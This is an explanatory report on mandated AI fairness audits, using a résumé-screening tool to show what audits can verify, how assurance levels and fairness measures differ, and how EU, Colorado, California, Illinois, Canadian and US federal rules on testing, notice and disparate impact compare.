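# Legally required audits of AI for fairness and transparency: what they can verify and where they fall short

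## What a legally required AI audit is

An AI audit examines an AI system against a stated criterion, using stated evidence, and reports a finding. Employers, lenders, public agencies and online platforms use AI systems to sort job applicants, price loans, allocate benefits and choose what people see. A growing number of laws require these organisations or their suppliers to test the systems for bias, explain them, document them or submit them to an auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists examples from the European Union, Canada, California and New York City. The word "audit" has no settled meaning in this field. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) notes that people use it for journalists' tests of a product from outside, engineers' checks of their own work before release, and reviews by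 outside firms with formal access and rules against conflicts of interest.

This report uses a résumé-screening tool as its running example. An employer receives more applications than its recruiters can read, so it buys the tool from a software company. The tool scores each résumé and passes those above a cut-off to a recruiter. The software company is the tool's developer, and the employer is its deployer. A law requires the employer to commission a bias audit.

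### The parts of an audit

The *auditee* is the organisation whose system the auditor examines. Here that is the employer, but the developer holds the code and perhaps much of the data, so the auditor may need things that the employer cannot supply. The *auditor* examines the tool and signs the result. The *criterion* is the condition that the tool must meet, the *evidence* is what the auditor relies on to judge whether it does, and the *finding* is that judgement. The *recipient* is whoever gets the finding and may act on it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a definition that names the auditee, the public, a regulator and a court as possible recipients. A finding that only the employer sees is of no use to an applicant. A 2026 California law requires the auditor to give the auditee a report that describes, among other things, any material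 gaps in the evidence or access (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

Much of the difficulty is in setting the criterion. Lam and colleagues, all affiliated with the audit firm BABL AI, ask for conditions that an auditor can verify and judge without ambiguity. "The tool passes women at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men" is one such condition (the ratio of the two rates is the impact ratio). "The tool is fair to women" is too vague, because two competent auditors could read the same records and disagree. Making a criterion precise always involves choosing what to measure. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's general standard for accountants' assurance work outside financial statements, gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one evaluator might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases, with different results.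 Similarly, the résumé tool might do well on selection rates and badly on how often it rejects people who could have done the job.

The criterion may concern how an organisation manages the tool rather than what the tool outputs. Kim and colleagues reserve "audit" for the examination of outcomes, and use "assurance" for work that also covers the process by which an organisation built and runs a system. The audits covered by the California law, however, assess the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs in order to comply with state law. An auditor could report favourably on an employer's bias policy and oversight committee without counting rejected applicants. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) further distinguishes the design of a control from its operation. For example, an employer may have a sensible rule that a recruiter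 must reread every résumé just below the cut-off, but recruiters may not follow it.

An auditor can gather evidence by testing the tool directly or by checking tests that the auditee has already run. Lam and colleagues base their procedure on the second approach because it is cheaper at scale and because, they argue, auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge their own rigour. They concede that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping. That seems to matter more than the advantages of the second approach when the auditee has something to hide, because checking the auditee's tests makes the auditor more dependent on what the auditee chose to test and hand over.

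### What resembles an audit

An employer that uses a résumé tool may also encounter several legal instruments other than audits. An *impact assessment* is the organisation's own written forecast of the tool's risks, with its plans to reduce them. Its output is open-ended, such as a ranked list of risks, whereas Lam and colleagues want an audit to reach a definite outcome such as pass or fail. A *conformity assessment* is a procedure in which someone, often the developer, declares before sale that a product meets legal requirements. In Cen and Alur's terms, it is prospective, while an audit of last year's applications is retrospective. Some scholars count conformity assessments as audits, and the two differ little when an outside body performs the assessment.

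An audit may produce a *certificate*, a short statement that the tool passed, usually without the reservations in the full report. A *disclosure* is information that the employer gives out, such as a notice telling applicants that software will score them. It involves no test unless somebody checks it. A regulator's *investigation* rests on public authority. The regulator sets its own questions, may impose penalties, and may use an audit report as part of its evidence. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs audits of very large online platforms and search engines, describes such audits as one of several sources of information for regulators.

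### Who the auditor is

An internal auditor works for the auditee, for example in its compliance department. A commissioned auditor is an outside firm that the auditee chooses and pays. A fully external auditor, such as a regulator, university researcher or journalist, has no such tie to the auditee. Cen and Alur make the same distinctions but call the commissioned auditor "external" and the fully external one "third-party". Other writers use "third-party" for both.

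More independent auditors tend to have less access. An internal auditor can usually see a great deal, but according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), outsiders rarely see the results of internal audits and do not regard them as credible. A journalist has no client to please but may see only what any job applicant sees. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades these arrangements. The scale starts with self-review, followed by review by a second team in the same reporting line, and then by a separate organisation that the auditee pays, which is how most third-party algorithmic audits work today. The top grade goes to an auditor whom somebody else appoints and pays, and who has enforceable rights of access.

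People disagree about whether being paid by the auditee disqualifies an auditor. Under the California text published by CalMatters, reasonable pay for the audit is not by itself a conflict of interest. Lam and colleagues also accept payment by the auditee if there are rigorous safeguards, and they point out that financial auditors are paid this way. The analogy is imperfect because financial auditing has long-established standards and supervisors, which AI auditing mostly lacks.

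### How much confidence the auditor claims

The level of assurance is how much confidence an auditor claims in a conclusion, and the IAASB recognises two levels. For *reasonable* assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states directly whether the tool meets the criterion. For *limited* assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest a material error. With the résumé tool, reasonable assurance might involve recalculating selection rates from the raw application log and following a sample of applications from submission to decision. Limited assurance might rest on interviews with the personnel department and a review of quarterly totals. A job applicant reading the two reports could easily miss the difference in assurance.

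Reasonable assurance falls short of certainty because auditors test samples, much of their evidence is persuasive but not conclusive, and they use judgement at every stage. The European Commission, which requires reasonable assurance in its platform audits, defines it as "high but not absolute". The level does not ordinarily correspond to a percentage. Raising the level of assurance also does not fix a badly chosen criterion, since the IAASB notes that criteria unsuitable for one level are unsuitable for the other.

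Deliberate deception is even harder to detect. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. They expect audits at the two lower levels to catch some honest mistakes but to be less likely to catch fraud, and they judged the two higher levels not yet feasible. The same reasoning applies to much smaller companies, such as vendors of hiring software, because an auditor who works mainly from what a company supplies has little evidence to contradict it.

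### From "it passed" to "people are treated fairly"

Someone who learns that the résumé tool passed its audit will probably conclude that it treats applicants fairly. The auditor may have claimed nothing of the kind. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) describes this mismatch: the public may expect assurance that a service works correctly, when the auditors were able to vouch only for the provider's internal controls. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of auditing standards for software that interprets DNA evidence, gives a sharper warning, that an audit can comply with its standard and lend credibility to an inadequate system. The inference from the pass to fair treatment needs at least seven premises:

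1. The measure captures the fairness that the law protects.
2. The data represent the people affected.
3. The disclosures are true and complete.
4. The methods and access could have revealed a fault.
5. The system examined is the one in use.
6. The auditor is able and willing to report what was found.
7. A bad finding leads to correction.

The inference requires all seven premises to be true. If someone is 90 per cent sure of each and treats them as independent, the chance that all seven hold is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 per cent. They are not independent (a company that conceals records is also more likely to look for a lenient auditor), so the figure only illustrates how fast modest doubts accumulate. If any premise is false, passing the audit is no longer a good reason to think the tool is fair, though the tool may still be fair.

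An adverse finding can rest on less evidence than a favorable one. If an auditor shows that the live tool marks down any résumé that mentions a women's college, that finding holds even if the auditor had limited access and missed other faults.

Each premise can fail while the other six hold. Suppose the tool passes equal shares of women and men, but it picks the strongest men and chooses almost at random among the women. Well-qualified women lose their chance of an interview, and recruiters then turn down many of the women who did get through. The auditor reports the selection rates correctly, but equal selection rates were the wrong measure of what the law protects.

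Accurate data may concern the wrong people. Suppose the developer openly gives the auditor records from its other customers, mostly firms that hire graduates for office work. The employer is hiring warehouse staff, many of whom have foreign qualifications or a string of short contracts, and the tool scores such résumés erratically. The data may also cover the right applicants but contain false entries. For example, staff may have recorded some of the tool's rejections as withdrawals, which removes those people from the calculation. These problems can arise without anyone intending them. The European Commission counts both unintentional and deliberate omissions and errors as misstatements, and it includes faults in a testing environment that the company provides.

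Even when everyone is candid, the auditor sometimes runs the wrong test. For example, an auditor with black-box access, who can only submit inputs and see outputs, sends in pairs of résumés that differ only in the first name, and the scores match. But the tool marks down long gaps in employment, which mothers have more often than fathers, and the test misses this because changing the names leaves the gaps as they were. Lam and colleagues describe a fault outside the scores, where the page layout can create a risk of bias if recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) takes from aerospace certification the general rule that finding faults of a whole system requires testing all of it together.

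A sound test can also go out of date. Suppose an auditor examines a tool in March, and in May the developer releases a new version or the employer raises the cut-off for a popular vacancy. The report is still accurate about the tool as it was in March, but it may not describe the tool now in use. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes like the employer's, where the model stays the same but the settings around it alter what it does.

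An audit can also fail because of the auditor, even when the records are complete and the method is adequate. If the auditor's calculations show that the tool passes women at a much lower rate than men, an inexperienced analyst might attribute the gap to chance, or a partner who hopes for next year's contract might move it from the conclusion to an appendix. Either way, the published report would mislead its readers.

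Correction can matter even when a tool has passed its audit. Where a law requires only that the employer have the tool audited and publish the result, "passed" may just mean that the audit took place. The employer can publish an unfavourable figure, comply fully, and keep using the tool. A genuine pass may also depend on correction, because an auditor may let the auditee repair faults before the report comes out, and the pass is then reliable only if the repair worked. Applicants whom the tool rejected before the repair gain nothing from it unless somebody reopens their applications.

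## What AI laws require companies and agencies to test, disclose and record

Few laws on AI decisions require an outside audit. New York City's Local Law 144 requires one for hiring tools, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires one for the largest online platforms. Most other laws rely on organisations to assess their own systems, or they give rights to people subject to those systems' decisions.

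A woman rejected by the résumé tool learns from a notice that software scored her application, and from an explanation which facts counted against her. Records let someone reconstruct the decision later, and human review may reverse it. Each of these measures concerns a single application, so none will show her whether the tool rejects women more often than men. That requires a bias test, which compares outcomes across groups.

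Laws that require a test seldom make any particular result unlawful. Any prohibition usually comes from discrimination law, which applies whether or not anyone has tested the tool.

| Law | Who must act | Main duties | Who sees the result | Is any result forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developer; some duties on deployer | Self-assessment, checks of data for bias, documentation, logs, human oversight, explanation | Regulators on request; the public sees a database entry | No numerical limit, but a non-compliant system may not go on sale |
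| Colorado, 2024 act (never took effect) | Developer and deployer | Reasonable care, yearly impact assessment, risk programme, notices | Attorney general; the public sees summaries | Failure to take reasonable care against discrimination |
| Colorado, 2026 act | Developer and deployer | Notice, explanation, correction, human review, records | The person refused; attorney general | None under the act itself |
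| California privacy rules | Deployer | Risk assessment, notice, access, opt-out or appeal | The person affected; privacy agency | No bias limit |
| California civil rights rules | Employer | Four years of records; testing is voluntary | Agency or court in a dispute | Unlawful discrimination, including by effect |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Employer | Notice | Workers and applicants | Discriminatory effect |
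| Canadian federal directive | Federal departments | Scored impact assessment, bias testing, peer review, explanation, recourse | The public | No score stops a project |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The others have uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking, public benefits and policing. The résumé tool falls under recruitment. A developer may argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people, as a tool that scores applicants does.

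Most of the duties fall on the developer, which the Act calls the "provider". Article 10 requires its training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The developer must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. This comes close to a bias test, but the Act sets no maximum gap between groups and lets the developer choose the measure. The technical file must include the metrics the developer used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, and dated and signed test reports. The developer must keep the file for ten years and give it to a regulator on request, but applicants have no right to read it.

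The system must also log events automatically as it runs, and both developer and deployer must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months is short for a discrimination case, because a rejected applicant may not suspect anything until much later. The deployer receives instructions on the system's accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets human overseers understand those limits, override the output and stay alert to "automation bias", the tendency to rely too readily on a machine. The employer, as deployer, must assign competent people to this oversight and tell applicants that it uses the system. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision may ask the deployer to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

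For nearly every use in Annex III, the developer carries out the conformity assessment itself. Under this procedure, called internal control, the developer checks its quality management system, examines its technical file, and confirms that its design process matches the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. The public can read the database entry, but it does not include the bias tests. The exception is biometric systems, which an outside body must assess unless the developer has fully applied recognised technical standards.

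According to the Act's preamble, legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience with product safety, while systems such as recruitment software pose different kinds of risk. The Commission may extend outside assessment later. The reasoning is partly sensible, since an inexperienced certifier can create false confidence. But it leaves job applicants relying on a company's judgement of its own product, and a regulator may never review the file.

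Some deployers must write a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use and send the results to a regulator. This duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover private employers that use résumé-screening tools.

These duties were originally due to apply to listed systems from 2 August 2026. The technical standards developers needed were late, and the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The date for AI inside regulated products is now 2 August 2028. A system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its developer significantly changes its design, so vendors have some reason to release systems before then and put off redesigning them.

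### Colorado replaces assessment with notice and review

In 2024 Colorado passed an AI law that went further than any other US state's, then withdrew it before its duties began. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive state AI law. The act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, write a yearly impact assessment, and review each year whether the system was causing such discrimination. Developers had to publish how they evaluated their systems and reduced bias. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, they also had to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system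 had caused discrimination or was reasonably likely to have done so. The penalty was $20,000 for each violation.

The 2024 act let the employer write the assessment itself, without an outside auditor. An applicant would have seen only a public summary of how the employer managed its risks. The act's strength was that it required the employer to look for discrimination before anyone complained and to keep a record that the attorney general could demand.

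Business opposition led legislators to postpone the act's start from February to June 2026. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued, arguing among other things that the act regulated commerce outside Colorado. The US Justice Department then joined the case on xAI's side. Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May. The Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The governor signed it on 14 May.

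Colorado's replacement for its AI Act drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. It also drops the duty to report risks of discrimination to the attorney general, as Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* notes. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires no bias test or audit. It still imposes a series of duties around each decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services.

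A developer must give deployers a description of the tool's intended and known harmful uses, the categories of its training data, its known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. The employer must tell applicants in advance that it uses the tool. A prominent public notice is enough. If the tool materially influences a rejection, the employer has 30 days to send the applicant a plain-language account of the decision and the tool's role. The applicant may then correct inaccurate personal data, but not an opinion, a prediction or the score itself. The applicant may also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, which the employer must arrange "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to overturn the decision, and have enough information to understand what drove the tool's output, and must not default to that output. The developer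 and deployer must both keep records for three years, including version numbers and logs of changes.

All of this depends on whether the tool "materially influenced" the decision. Under the statute, its output must have been more than a minimal factor and must have affected the outcome. An employer could try to argue that the tool had no material influence because a recruiter made the final choice. The attorney general's rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, are meant to prevent that. According to the adopted text, quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the rules presume material influence if the tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision.

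To rebut the presumption, the employer must show that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the score, with enough time, expertise and authority to do so. Evidence that the employer decided against the tool's output also helps. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees their scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it by documenting the review. A manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list cannot. If the rebuttal succeeds, the act does not cover the decision, so the applicant loses the explanation and the right to reconsideration. The presumption concerns only whether the act covers the decision, not whether anyone discriminated.

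Staney reports that once a decision falls under the act, the employer has 15 days to answer a request for more information. It must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days. The reviewer is not allowed to use AI assistance.

How much an explanation must contain was disputed while the rules were in draft. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) treated a reference to the company's "internal standards or policies" as too vague and "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough. It also required deployers to disclose any score behind a decision and any inference they had drawn, for example about an applicant's socioeconomic status from her work history and address. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated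 Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce to a later draft that required deployers to name each source of personal data and to release scores on request. He argued that tracing every source may be impossible for large users and that people could use released scores to work out a proprietary model.

The duties begin on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. In April 2026 a federal magistrate judge barred enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on a motion that xAI has yet to file. The law firm Proskauer quotes the order, which lets xAI file within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under the 2024 act or any law that replaces it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the order also protects companies from penalties for violations that occur before the bar ends.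 If that protection extends fully to the new act, companies that unlawfully handle the first rejections of 2027 may never be penalized.

Once enforcement starts, only the attorney general can bring a case under the act. Until 2030, the office must usually give the company 60 days to fix the problem first. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs an additional 0.4 of a full-time position. That allows for very few investigations under a law that covers seven sectors and has no minimum company size.

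### California's two sets of rules

California regulates the same employer through its privacy law and its civil rights law. The privacy rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they bind only businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in yearly revenue or the personal data of 100,000 consumers or households. They also apply only where a system makes a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

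Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports complaints during the drafting that California's definition could cover spreadsheets, calculators and tools that merely assist people. The privacy agency narrowed the definition in response. In the running example, the California rules cover the rejection of résumés below the cut-off because nobody reads them, but may not cover decisions about those above it, which recruiters do read.

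A covered business must give notice before use, explain on request how the system produced its output, and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Hiring tools can be exempt from the duty to offer an opt-out or appeal if the business uses them solely to assess ability to do the job and they work for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer relying on this exemption has good reason to run a bias test, because without one it would struggle to show that the tool does not unlawfully discriminate.

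The privacy rules also require a risk assessment, in which the business weighs the benefits of its processing against the risks to the people concerned, including discrimination. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks outweigh its benefits, but the business itself decides whether they do. It must send the privacy agency a summary and an executive's attestation, with the first filings due by 1 April 2028. It must also give the full assessment to the agency or the attorney general on request, but applicants do not receive it.

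Regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council, which have applied to employers since October 2025, confirm that an employer can break the law by using an automated system with a discriminatory effect. They do not require testing, but when an applicant brings a claim, the quality, recency and scope of the employer's anti-bias testing, the results, and the employer's response to them are relevant evidence. Employers must keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

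This gives the employer an incentive to test well, because a careless or outdated test will not persuade a court. The rules also cover how the employer responds to the findings, which many audit laws do not address. The weakness is that testing can produce evidence against the employer, so a company that suspects a problem may prefer not to test. The rules set no separate penalty for this, though a court may hold the absence of testing against the company.

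### Illinois and Canada

Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has made it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. Employers may not use postcodes as a stand-in for protected traits, and they must tell workers and applicants that they use AI for such decisions. The act does not require employers to test or assess the AI, so an employer can comply with the notice duty without knowing its selection rates. An applicant can complain to the state's Department of Human Rights and eventually go to court, a right that Colorado's new act does not provide.

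An older Illinois law does require figures from employers that rely solely on AI analysis of recorded video interviews to choose whom to meet. Each year, these employers must report the race and ethnicity of the applicants they advanced, those they did not advance, and those they hired. A state department then analyses the data for racial bias and reports its findings to the governor and legislature. The law is unusual in having a public body, with no stake in the product, do the analysis. However, an employer can easily avoid the duty by having a person glance at the recordings, since it then no longer relies "solely" on the software.

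Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and leaves private employers and lenders alone. Before a department puts a system into use, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the decision, the data and the people affected. The answers produce a raw impact score. If the department's planned safeguards earn at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation points, it deducts 15 per cent from that score. The result places the system at one of four levels:

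- Level I: up to 25 per cent of the maximum score
- Level II: 26 to 50 per cent
- Level III: 51 to 75 per cent
- Level IV: above 75 per cent

Suppose a benefits system scores 56 per cent before safeguards. With enough mitigation points, the score falls to 47.6 per cent (56 × 0.85) and the system moves from level III to level II. A human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, but the system may decide alone at the lower levels. A department that grades its own safeguards therefore has a motive to grade them generously.

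To compensate, the directive requires departments to publish the completed assessment and, for systems above level I, to have experts review the system and publish the review or a summary. Departments must also test the data for unintended bias before launch, monitor the results afterwards, explain decisions to the people affected, and tell them how to challenge a decision. Outsiders can read the department's answers and dispute them, which neither the EU's internal control nor California's risk assessment allows. Like the EU's rules, the directive does not forbid any particular gap between groups.

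### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In the United States, the doctrine of disparate impact gives an auditor's selection rates their legal weight. Without it, a tool that passes women at 60 per cent of the rate for men would raise no legal problem unless somebody intended the difference. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine in employment law in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

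Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to make enforcing this liability a low priority and to review pending cases that relied on it. It also instructed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose such liability. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, told its staff to close charges that rested only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed the parts of its civil rights regulations that barred its grant recipients from practices with a discriminatory effect.

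Supporters of the order argue that the doctrine presses employers to balance their workforce by race and sex, which is itself discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven had broken the law by discarding the results of a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well. An employer may take such a step only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Weakening that liability therefore makes it harder for an employer to justify a correction after a bad audit, especially one that takes group membership into account. Removing an irrelevant criterion, such as a penalty for gaps in employment, carries much less risk.

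An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, so applicants can still file a charge with the EEOC and sue after it closes the charge. But they lose the agency's investigators and its power to demand records, a serious loss when the proof is data about thousands of other applicants. State agencies in California and Illinois can act under their own laws. Colorado's 2026 act leaves the state's existing anti-discrimination law in place and voids contract terms that would shift a vendor's own liability for such discrimination to an employer, or the reverse.

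The states also face federal pressure. Another executive order, in December 2025, set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a further federal proposal also named the ban, which Colorado had by then repealed. A state that requires only notices and appeals gives the federal government less to challenge, whatever its legislators' reasons for choosing those requirements.

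### Notice and appeal in place of audits

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents Colorado's replacement act as a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. This shift has considerable advantages. Under the impact assessments that Colorado abandoned, companies would have assessed themselves and mostly kept the results private, so a rejected applicant would have gained nothing directly. Under the new act, she learns that a tool counted against her, can correct errors such as a wrong employment date, and can have a person review the decision. She may also learn enough to bring a discrimination claim she would not otherwise have considered. Legislators also avoid having to choose a single measure of fairness for banks, landlords and schools.

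Providing notice and appeal takes money and staff, though. AFSA (2026), a trade association of consumer lenders, told the attorney general that human review needs qualified reviewers, training, access to primary evidence and a tracking system, and that firms might have two months or less to put these in place. The Chamber of Commerce objected to the October draft of the presumption, which applied when a decision agreed with the tool's output. The Chamber said this confused correlation with causation, because the presumption would cover a reviewer who reached the same answer independently. Consumer groups worried instead that the rules were too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers go on avoiding responsibility for harm.

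The stronger objection to replacement is that individual explanations don't reveal differences in pass rates between groups. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the tool passes 200 of the men and 120 of the women. The impact ratio is 0.6, well below the four-fifths rule of thumb. The employer sends the 880 rejected women accurate explanations, and for many of them the reason is a gap in employment. Each of these women can see that the reason is true of her, but she can't see that the same criterion removed women at a much higher rate than men.

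Now suppose that 5 per cent of the rejected applicants of each sex request human review, and reviewers reverse a quarter of those decisions. Eleven women and ten men get through, and the ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.62. Reaching 0.8 with the men's appeals unchanged would take 48 successful appeals by women, which would require 192 appeals at the same success rate. The figures are invented, but appeals generally have this limitation because they correct decisions only for people who request review, while a biased criterion also affects those who don't.

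Appeals can find errors that a bias test misses, such as a tool misreading one person's foreign degree even though its selection rates are equal across groups. The EU and California both combine some form of assessment with rights for individuals. Colorado could have kept a short yearly comparison of selection rates alongside its new rights, at modest extra cost to an employer that already holds the data. Colorado's act requires companies to keep records that demonstrate their compliance, but it does not require any comparison between groups, so an employer can comply fully without keeping the figures needed to make one.

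## What fairness measures show and what they leave out

Anyone who compares how the résumé tool treats women and men has to choose a measure, and the choice can decide whether the tool passes. No common measure fully captures the fairness that the law protects. The simplest ones count only who got through, regardless of who could have done the job. Others take ability into account, but they need information that employers seldom have.

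### The main measures

A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants whom the tool passes. In the earlier example, where the impact ratio was 0.6, the rates were 20 per cent for men and 12 per cent for women. The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between the two rates, here 8 percentage points.

The ratio can improve while the gap widens. Suppose the employer lowers the cut-off until the tool passes 95 per cent of men and 80 per cent of women. The gap nearly doubles, to 15 points, but the ratio rises to 0.84, above the four-fifths threshold. The tool now rejects women four times as often as men (20 per cent against 5). An employer can therefore improve its ratio by loosening the stage that the auditor examines and making the real choice at a later stage.

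Other common measures compare the tool's decisions with applicants' actual ability, or with how the tool would have treated the same person if they had belonged to another group.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Must the auditor know who was truly qualified? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Selected ÷ applied, within a group | No |
| Impact ratio | Group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | No |
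| Demographic parity gap | One group's selection rate − another's | No |
| Miss rate (false negative rate) | Qualified applicants rejected ÷ all qualified applicants | Yes |
| False positive rate | Unqualified applicants selected ÷ all unqualified applicants | Yes |
| Precision | Qualified applicants selected ÷ all applicants selected | Yes, for those selected |
| Calibration | At each score, qualified applicants ÷ all applicants with that score; equal across groups | Yes |
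| Counterfactual fairness | An applicant's chance of selection = her chance had she belonged to the other group | No, but the auditor needs a causal model |

A tool has *equal error rates* if both groups have the same miss rate and the same false positive rate. It is *calibrated* if women and men with the same score, such as 80, are equally likely to be qualified. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) defines these conditions for scores that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. She points out that a calibrated score can still have unequal precision above a cut-off, because one group's passing scores may cluster just above the cut-off while the other's cluster near the top.

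The "yes" entries in the table are a serious practical obstacle. An employer sees the work only of the people it hires, so an auditor cannot calculate the miss rate from ordinary records. For those hired, the usual evidence of ability is a supervisor's rating. If supervisors underrate women, a tool can be perfectly calibrated to the ratings and reproduce the bias in them.

Counterfactual fairness does not require ratings, but it does require a causal model of which parts of a résumé depend on sex. Changing only the first name leaves employment gaps as they were, and those may also depend on sex. Hiring data cannot fully settle which model is right, and two auditors with different models may reach opposite conclusions about the same tool.

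### The three steps of a disparate impact case

A disparate impact claim under Title VII has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out from the statute:

1. The worker shows that the employer uses a particular practice that causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
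3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The requirement of job-relatedness goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, thinks the law should apply the same test to a machine that scores résumés, by asking whether it measures what the job requires.

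An impact ratio doesn't show whether an employer can justify a disparity. Two employers' tools could each pass women at 0.6 times the men's rate and still lead to opposite legal outcomes. Suppose one employer is hiring lorry drivers, and its tool rejects people without a heavy-vehicle licence, which fewer women hold. That employer can easily justify its criterion. If the other is hiring warehouse staff and its tool marks down gaps in employment, it has to show that people with gaps do the work less well.

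Even at the first step, a low ratio may not be enough. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery relied on evidence that some of its jobs were held mostly by white workers and others mostly by nonwhite workers. The Supreme Court required them to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. In 1991, Congress reversed the Court's ruling on who has to prove the business justification but left the causation requirement in place. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) examines 15 US legal actions over algorithms and reports that courts generally want evidence that the challenged practice caused a disparity that is large enough to matter and unlikely to be due to chance. Plaintiffs often add regressions that control for legitimate business factors.

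The four-fifths rule belongs to this first step. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, that is, produced evidence that it is job-related. The 0.8 line helps to identify which procedures have such an impact. As Chien and colleagues note, the EEOC itself has described the rule as "merely a rule of thumb" that may be inappropriate in some circumstances, while machine-learning researchers have often treated it as if it were the whole doctrine. (They also write that the Supreme Court endorsed the rule in *Griggs*, which cannot be right, since the guidelines came seven years later.)

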